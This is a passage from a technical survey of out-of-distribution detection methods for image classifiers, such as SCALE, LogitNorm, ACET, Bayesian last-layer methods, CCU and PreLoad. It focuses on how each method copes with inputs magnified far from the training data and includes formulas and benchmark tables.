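where "strongest" means above the 85th percentile in their ImageNet tests. It multiplies every feature by eʳ and then computes the energy. If a few units hold nearly all the activation, r is close to 1. If the activation is spread evenly, r can approach 6.7.

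Xu and colleagues argue that ordinary images have the larger r. They model the pre-ReLU activations as Gaussian and observe that the mean is larger relative to the spread for ImageNet photographs than for several sets of outliers. They derive from this that the strongest units account for a smaller share of the total activation in ordinary images. This is consistent with the peaks that Sun and colleagues found in the activations of outliers.

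For example, suppose two images each have 15 units with an activation of 2. The other 85 units are at 0.4 for an ordinary image and 0.1 for an outlier. The ratio is then 2.13 for the ordinary image and 1.28 for the outlier, so the factors are 8.4 and 3.6. If both images had a largest logit of 10, SCALE would raise it to 84 for the ordinary image and 36 for the outlier.

SCALE fails when features are magnified. Multiplying z by α multiplies both sums by α, so r stays the same. Tripling the outlier's features leaves its factor at 3.6 but raises its largest logit to 108, and it then looks more ordinary than the ordinary image. SCALE uses the distribution of activation across units as a second signal, but this does not reduce the effect of length on the energy score.

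Logit Scaling squares the ratio instead of putting it in an exponent, counts only the top 5% of activations as strongest, and multiplies the logits instead of the features:

$$E = -\ln \sum_i e^{S f_i}, \qquad S = r(z)^2.$$

Magnification doesn't change its factor, for the same reason. Multiplying the features has a different effect from multiplying the logits only if the output layer has biases. Suppose the features contribute (2, 1.5) to the logits and the biases add (0, 1), so class 2 wins by 2.5 to 2. Multiplying the features by 4 gives logits of (8, 7), and class 1 wins. Multiplying the logits by a positive number can't change the winner. Djurisic and colleagues accordingly list SCALE among the methods that can affect accuracy, although Xu and colleagues measured 76.18% accuracy on ImageNet both with and without it.

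AdaSCALE, by Regmi (2026), in *AdaSCALE*, also varies how many activations count as strongest. It changes a few unimportant pixels slightly and measures how much the strongest activations shift, because they tend to shift more for outliers. Its estimate of how outlying an input looks is

$$Q' = \lambda Q + C,$$

where Q is the total shift, C is the sum of the strongest activations after the change, and λ is a weight. C tends to be higher for ordinary images and keeps the estimate from becoming too extreme. AdaSCALE then ranks Q′ against its values for a small set of ordinary images, of which ten can be enough. A high rank means that more activations count as strongest, which lowers the ratio and so the factor.

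This estimate does react to magnification. In a bias-free network, a fixed pixel change shifts the features by the same amount at every α, as long as it doesn't move the input into another linear region. Q therefore stays the same while C grows with α, so AdaSCALE treats a strongly magnified input as a likely outlier and gives it a small factor. But the ratio can't fall below 1, because the strongest activations can't add up to more than the total. This gives the factor a minimum, while the logits grow without limit as α increases, so for large enough α the input still looks more ordinary.

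### Removing the logit norm during training

LogitNorm changes the training loss instead. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, want to remove a network's incentive to keep lengthening the logits of training images that it already classifies correctly. They therefore divide the logit vector f by its length before applying the softmax:

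$$\text{loss} = -\ln \frac{e^{f_y/(\tau\|f\|)}}{\sum_i e^{f_i/(\tau\|f\|)}},$$

where y is the correct class and τ is a constant, 0.04 for CIFAR-10. Multiplying f by any positive number leaves this loss unchanged, so only the direction of the logits matters.

For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the average share of outlying images that passed at the 95% setting fell from 49.5% to 15.7% across six image sets, with plain confidence as the score in both cases. Accuracy hardly changed. Adding a penalty on the logit norm to the usual loss instead raised the share to 57.6%.

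The detector doesn't normalise the logits at test time, so their length still affects confidence. Length is also more informative after training with LogitNorm. With the usual loss, the average logit norm was 12.8 for CIFAR-10 images and 10.9 for house numbers, a difference of 15%. With LogitNorm, the averages were 1.48 and 0.49. The LogitNorm loss doesn't depend on the logits' length, so it doesn't directly explain this gap.

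When logits are normalised only during training, a magnified input still reaches a confidence close to 1, though it may need a larger factor. If logits grow in proportion to the input, an average house number must be magnified by 3.0 to match the logit norm of an average CIFAR-10 image, compared with 1.2 under the usual loss. Normalising the logits at test time too would stop their magnification from affecting confidence, but it would also remove the difference in average logit norm between CIFAR-10 images (1.48) and house numbers (0.49).

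### Results on ordinary photographs

The table compares these methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using OpenOOD v1.5, a standard benchmark. Near outliers closely resemble ImageNet's photographs, and far outliers less so. Each cell gives the share of outliers that passed at the 95% setting, followed by the AUROC.

| Method | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 65.7%, 76.0% | 51.5%, 85.2% |
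| Energy | 68.6%, 75.9% | 38.4%, 89.5% |
| LogitNorm with plain confidence | 68.6%, 74.6% | 31.3%, 91.5% |
| SCALE | 59.8%, 81.4% | 16.5%, 96.5% |
| Logit Scaling | 59.3%, 81.4% | 16.9%, 96.5% |

SCALE and Logit Scaling perform nearly equally, and both let through less than half as many far outliers as energy alone. Near outliers remain hard for every method to detect, and LogitNorm does slightly worse on them than ordinary training.

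Regmi reports that AdaSCALE lowers SCALE's pass rates for the same type of network by 12.95% for near outliers and 16.79% for far ones. These must be relative reductions, since SCALE let only 16.5% of far outliers pass. Applying them to the rates in the table gives about 52% for near outliers and 14% for far ones. AdaSCALE requires more computation than SCALE because it also processes a second, altered copy of every image.

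Scaling works less well on transformers, whose features can be negative. Djurisic and colleagues set negative features to zero before computing their scaling factor. In a separate ImageNet comparison, Logit Scaling combined with ReAct's cap on activations missed 19.7% of outliers with a ResNet-50 but 57.6% with a vision transformer.

The published tests of SCALE, Logit Scaling and LogitNorm, and Regmi's comparisons with SCALE, all use images of ordinary brightness from other datasets, so they don't show how the methods handle magnified inputs. Judging by their formulas, all four methods would fail at large factors, but how large a factor this takes in a trained network is unknown. A simple experiment could measure it.

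## Networks altered to be uncertain far from the data

Changing only the outlier score doesn't stop the logits from growing along every ray, so several researchers have changed the network instead. The limit theorem applies to a softmax of piecewise affine logits, so a method that guarantees low confidence far from the data must give up either the softmax or the piecewise affine logits. This guarantee doesn't cover unfamiliar photographs of ordinary brightness, so the method has to be tested on those separately.

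### Logits that fade with distance

A radial basis function network compares an input x with stored training inputs x_l. Its logit for class k is

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l c_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2},$$

where the c_{kl} are learned weights and γ sets how quickly a training input's influence fades. Every term shrinks towards zero as x moves away from the training data, so far away all the logits are nearly equal.

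Hein and colleagues turned this into a theorem with an explicit distance. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training input, and let D be the largest total difference between two classes' weights, the maximum of Σ_l |c_{jl} − c_{kl}| over all pairs j and k. No exponential exceeds e^{−γr²}, so no two logits can differ by more than De^{−γr²}. Every class probability is therefore within ε of 1/K whenever

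$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{D}{\ln(1 + K\varepsilon)}.$$

With ten classes, γ = 1 and D = 100, every probability lies between 0.09 and 0.11 once the distance r reaches 2.64. Making the weights a hundred times larger raises that distance only to 3.40. The guarantee covers inputs far away in any direction, not just scaled-up ones.

The distance is the weak point for ordinary outliers because it compares images pixel by pixel. Moving a photograph's subject slightly to one side can change the image a lot by this measure, while a picture of something new can be close to a training image. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, call it a relatively bad distance between images. Hein and colleagues presented radial basis function networks as proof that classifiers with this property exist, but did not test them on outliers. They called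 a similar result for neural networks a very important open problem.

### Training on noise

For images, Hein and colleagues proposed ACET, which keeps the ReLU network and changes its training loss to

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \ln p_{y_j}(x_j) \;+\; \lambda \cdot \operatorname*{mean}_{Z}\; \max_{u \in B(Z)} \ln c(u).$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on n training images x_j, where p_{y_j} is the probability of the correct class. In the second term, Z is a random noise image, B(Z) contains every image u that differs from Z by at most 0.3 in each pixel, and c(u) is the network's confidence on u. Training searches B(Z) for the u with the highest confidence and then lowers the network's confidence on it. The second term is smallest when all classes get equal probability.

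With λ = 1, half of each batch is noise. The search takes 40 gradient steps, so by a rough count each update needs about twenty times the computation of an ordinary one. Prediction needs no extra computation. A variant called CEDA needs less computation in training because it skips the search and lowers confidence only on the noise images themselves. The table shows average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

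| Images | Normal training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

CEDA has the lowest possible confidence on plain noise, but a search near the noise still finds images that it classifies with near-certainty. ACET removes most of these. Both methods also lower confidence on house numbers, which neither saw in training, and ACET raises the AUROC for them from 85.0% to 98.1%. For CIFAR-100 the AUROC goes from 85.6% to 85.2%, so training on noise did not improve detection of the outliers that most resemble the training photographs.

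Results on other training sets follow the same pattern. ACET lowered a digit classifier's average confidence on clothing from 65.4% to 23.9%, but its confidence on handwritten letters fell only from 82.1% to 75.2%. Some of the confidence on letters is justified, since a handwritten "o" can look exactly like a zero. Test error changed by less than half a percentage point on all four training sets.

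ACET only changes the weights, so the limit theorem still applies. Hein and colleagues repeated their search for the smallest scaling factor that raises confidence on uniform noise to 99.9%.

| Training set | Median α, normal training | Median α, ACET |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

For the digit classifier, the limit no longer matters in practice, because no real input is that large. For the CIFAR-100 network, ACET did not change the median. The noise used in training stays within or close to the valid pixel range, so the loss does not directly constrain the network's output on magnified images.

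### Averaging over uncertain weights

Kristiadi and colleagues replaced the single value of each weight with a Gaussian distribution and averaged the predictions over it. With two classes, the network needs only one logit f, and the probability of class 1 is σ(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). If the weights are uncertain, so is f. When f has mean m and variance v, the average probability is approximately

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right).$$

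This is the probit approximation, which swaps the logistic curve for the very similar cumulative curve of a normal distribution.

Far out along a ray, the mean and the standard deviation of f both grow in proportion to α. Suppose they are 2α and α. The expression inside σ is then

$$\frac{2\alpha}{\sqrt{1 + \pi\alpha^2/8}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi/8}} \approx 3.19,$$

so confidence levels off at about 0.96 instead of approaching 1. Exact averaging would give 0.977, the chance that a normal variable with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 is positive. If the standard deviation were 4α, the limit would be about 0.69. What matters is the ratio of the two growth rates, and nothing forces it to be small.

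Kristiadi and colleagues prove an upper bound on the limit, and show that it is enough to make only the last layer's weights uncertain. In that case the bound is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}}}\right),$$

where μ holds the average weights and λ_min is their variance in the direction where they are least uncertain. One well-determined direction can make this bound useless. If ‖μ‖ is 5 and the smallest standard deviation is 0.1, the bound is indistinguishable from 1.

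A Laplace approximation produces the Gaussian over the weights from an already trained network. The Gaussian is centred on the trained weights and is wide in directions where changing them barely affects the training loss. This needs no retraining, and with two classes the approximate prediction keeps the original decision boundary. The user must still choose a prior variance. A larger variance lowers confidence far from the data, but also on ordinary inputs, so it is chosen using both ordinary validation images and uniform noise.

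In two-class problems, the last-layer version distinguished test images from noise magnified by a factor of 100 with an AUROC of 93.6% to 99.8%. Confidence on ordinary images fell too, for example from 96.3% to 76.4% on a pair of CIFAR-10 classes. For the full sets of classes, which the theorem does not cover, the noise was magnified by a factor of 2,000. The table gives the AUROCs, including one for a set of ordinary-sized outliers for each network.

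| Training set | Magnified noise, last layer uncertain | Magnified noise, all layers uncertain | Ordinary-sized outliers | Single weights | Last layer uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9.6% | 97.3% | letters | 89.2% | 92.0% |
| SVHN | 99.6% | 94.0% | CIFAR-10 | 95.4% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 87.6% | SVHN | 95.8% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.9% | 84.2% | SVHN | 78.8% | 80.4% |

With single weights, the AUROC for the magnified noise was never above 12%, so this is a large improvement on three of the four training sets. On MNIST, the last-layer version still gave the noise an average confidence of 99.9%. Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that all their Bayesian methods perform well on magnified noise, but the MNIST result does not fit that conclusion. For ordinary-sized outliers, the gains from an uncertain last layer are small, between 0.6 and 2.8 points across all the sets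 they tested.

The last-layer version adds little computing time. Predicting the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2, while the version with all layers uncertain took 151 seconds.

### Uncertainty that outgrows the logits

For confidence to fall to chance level far from the data, the standard deviation of the network's output has to grow faster than its mean. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) achieve this in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* by adding infinitely many ReLUs with random weights.

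On a line, the construction places units max(0, x − c) at evenly spaced positions c > 0 and gives each an independent random weight with mean zero. At a point x, only the units with c < x are on, and each adds variance in proportion to (x − c)². In the limit of ever more closely spaced units, the total is

$$s^2 \int_0^x (x - c)^2\, dc = \frac{s^2 x^3}{3},$$

where s² sets the overall scale. Moving outward switches on more units, which is why the variance grows with the cube of the distance. With finitely many units, growth would drop back to the square after the last one switched on. A mirror-image set covers negative x, and for inputs with many entries the method averages the variances over the entries.

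The method adds this variance to each logit's existing variance and leaves the mean unchanged. In the two-class example, suppose the added variance is 0.1α³.

| α | Single weights | Gaussian weights | Gaussian weights plus added variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 10 | above 0.9999 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 100 | above 0.9999 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | above 0.9999 | 0.96 | 0.58 |

Confidence still rises at first, then falls slowly because the expression inside σ shrinks only in proportion to 1/√α. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that, for any number of classes K and any nonzero input, every class probability tends to 1/K, provided the prediction uses a linearised network and the probit approximation. When they magnified test images from the four usual image sets, confidence fell to that level at fairly small factors.

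The added variance is almost zero near the training data, so ordinary predictions barely change, but the basic method also has little effect on ordinary outliers. An image can be near the training data in pixels but far from it in features, so a second version adds the same kind of variance based on the activations of every hidden layer. The table gives the share of outliers that passed at the 95% setting, averaged over five outlier sets.

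| Training set | Single weights | Last layer uncertain | Extended, tuned on ordinary images | Extended, tuned with noise as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.2% | 24.8% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| SVHN | 17.8% | 15.7% | 13.8% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.9% | 29.8% | 29.6% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.2% | 69.5% | 65.8% | 63.0% |

The extension helps greatly on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it adds almost nothing unless its tuning includes noise images. Tuning with noise makes the probabilities on ordinary images slightly less accurate. Kristiadi and colleagues expected this, because outliers often lie close to training data, and a single scale for each layer cannot give the outliers high variance while keeping variance low for the training data. Prediction takes only about one more pass through the network.

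### Weighing two densities

Meinke and Hein's method, CCU (certified certain uncertainty), estimates how likely an input is under two distributions, one for ordinary images and one for outliers. If p_in and p_out are the two densities, the final probability of class y is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\, p_{\text{softmax}}(y \mid x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

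An input keeps its softmax probabilities if it is much more likely under the density for ordinary images than under the density for outliers. If the reverse is true, every class gets a probability of nearly 1/K, where K is the number of classes, but the predicted class never changes. Unlike density scores computed on features, both densities apply to the image itself and use a distance that accounts for how pixels vary together.

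Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians, and training keeps every outlier Gaussian at least twice as wide as the widest ordinary one. Narrow Gaussians fall off faster, so p_in/p_out tends to zero in every direction. The confidence is at most

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + (K-1)\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)}\right),$$

which tends to 1/K. With ten classes and a density ratio of 0.001, it is at most 0.101. Meinke and Hein also derive an explicit distance from the training data beyond which confidence must be this close to uniform.

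The same idea gives a bound that holds for every input within a radius R of an image. The bound uses the value p_in would have if the image were R closer to each ordinary Gaussian, and the value p_out would have if it were R farther from each outlier Gaussian. Meinke and Hein applied this to 200 images of uniform noise for each training set. They took the largest neighbourhood around each image in which CCU's confidence is provably at most 1.1/K, then searched it for images that other methods would accept.

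For normally trained networks, every search found an image with higher confidence than the median ordinary image. Searches found such an image in 0% to 3.5% of cases for ACET and in none for CCU. These results concern overconfidence that occurs without magnifying the input, but only near noise.

For ordinary outliers, the informative comparison is with outlier exposure, an existing method that trains a classifier to assign equal probability to every class on a large set of unrelated images. Meinke and Hein used the same auxiliary images for outlier exposure, CCU and ACET, taken from a collection of 80 million small photographs. The table gives the AUROCs.

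| Training set and outliers | Normal training | ACET | Outlier exposure | CCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, letters | 89.2% | 95.0% | 95.8% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 95.8% | 93.7% | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 78.8% | 73.9% | 93.5% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 78.6% | 77.2% | 81.6% | 80.2% |

CCU does much better than normal training, but outlier exposure does about as well without a density model. The auxiliary photographs therefore seem to account for most of the gain on ordinary outliers, while the density model provides CCU's guarantee. ACET did not benefit from the photographs on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, possibly because the neighbourhood of a real photograph can contain images much like the training data.

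A simplified calculation suggests why the densities add so little. Suppose ordinary data follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and outliers follow one with a standard deviation of 2, both with the same centre, in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image. At distance d from the centre, the ratio of the ordinary density to the outlier density is 2⁷⁸⁴e^{−3d²/8}, which is about 10¹³ at d = 37 and about 10⁻¹² at d = 39. The densities therefore act almost like a switch between these distances, and an outlier on the near side keeps whatever confidence the softmax gives it.

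Besides needing auxiliary images, CCU requires fitting its two mixtures along with the classifier. Test error on CIFAR-100 rose from 23.3% to 25.9%, although Meinke and Hein report no loss of accuracy overall. On the other four training sets, it rose by at most 0.2 points.

### An extra class with a quadratic logit

PreLoad, the method in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, avoids density models. It adds one class for outliers, with the logit

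$$f_{K+1} = \sum_j w_j z_j^2 + b, \qquad w_j > 0.$$

The original logits are weighted sums of the features z, so when the features grow in proportion to α, these logits grow at most that fast. The new logit grows with α², so it eventually exceeds all of them.

To see what this does at different input sizes, suppose there are two ordinary classes and an input activates only one feature, with value u. The ordinary logits are u and 0, and the outlier logit is 0.01u² + 2.

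| Input | u | Probability of class 1 | Probability of outlier class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak features | 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Typical training image | 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Training image, magnified fivefold | 50 | above 0.9999 | below 0.0001 |
| Training image, magnified tenfold | 100 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Training image, magnified twentyfold | 200 | below 0.0001 | above 0.9999 |

The constant b can catch inputs with weak features and the square catches those with very large ones, so a single class can serve as both a lower and an upper limit on feature size. The network can still be overconfident about a moderately magnified input whose features fall between those limits.

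For almost every input to a ReLU network, the probability of the outlier class tends to 1 as the scaling factor α grows. The published theorem assumes that the matrix mapping inputs to features has no identical rows. This assumption often fails, because any two switched-off units give two rows of zeros, but the proof only needs at least one feature to grow without limit. If every feature stops growing along a ray, the outlier class may not get the highest probability, but the original logits stop growing too.

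PreLoad is trained with cross-entropy on the ordinary images plus cross-entropy on 300,000 auxiliary images labelled as outliers. When tested on uniform noise multiplied by 10,000, it accepted none of the noise as ordinary on any of five training sets, while normally trained networks accepted at least 99.4%.

An extra class with an ordinary, linear logit gave unpredictable results in that test. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, an average of 20% of the magnified noise went undetected across five training runs, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. Those figures are consistent with four runs that detected all the noise and one that detected none. Such variation is expected because a linear outlier logit is the largest far from the data only if it happens to grow fastest.

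On unmagnified images, the linear version did about as well as PreLoad. The table gives the share of outliers that passed at the 95% setting, averaged over six outlier sets, two of which were noise. It also includes a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the features of a normally trained network. This mixture, too, detected all the magnified noise.

| Training set | Normal training | Gaussian mixture on features | Extra class, linear | PreLoad |
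|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.9% | 47.7% | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70.6% | 35.1% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| SVHN | 23.7% | 8.0% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.1% | 38.0% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 66.0% | 27.5% | 25.9% |

The Gaussian mixture gives perfect results on magnified noise but poor results on ordinary outliers, while the linear class does the reverse. As with CCU, most of the improvement at ordinary size comes from training on auxiliary outliers, and the quadratic logit helps mainly at large α.

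The averages also don't show how much the result depends on the outliers. With CIFAR-100 images as outliers for a CIFAR-10 network, PreLoad reduced the share that passed from 58.8% after normal training to 27.3%. With the two datasets swapped, the share rose slightly, from 79.2% to 80.5%.

PreLoad adds almost no computation at prediction time, but it needs the auxiliary images and new training. Fine-tuning an existing network for ten epochs (passes through the training set) preserved the perfect result on magnified noise. However, the fine-tuned networks missed an average of 12.0% of ordinary-sized outliers on CIFAR-10 and 39.5% on CIFAR-100, more than networks trained from scratch.
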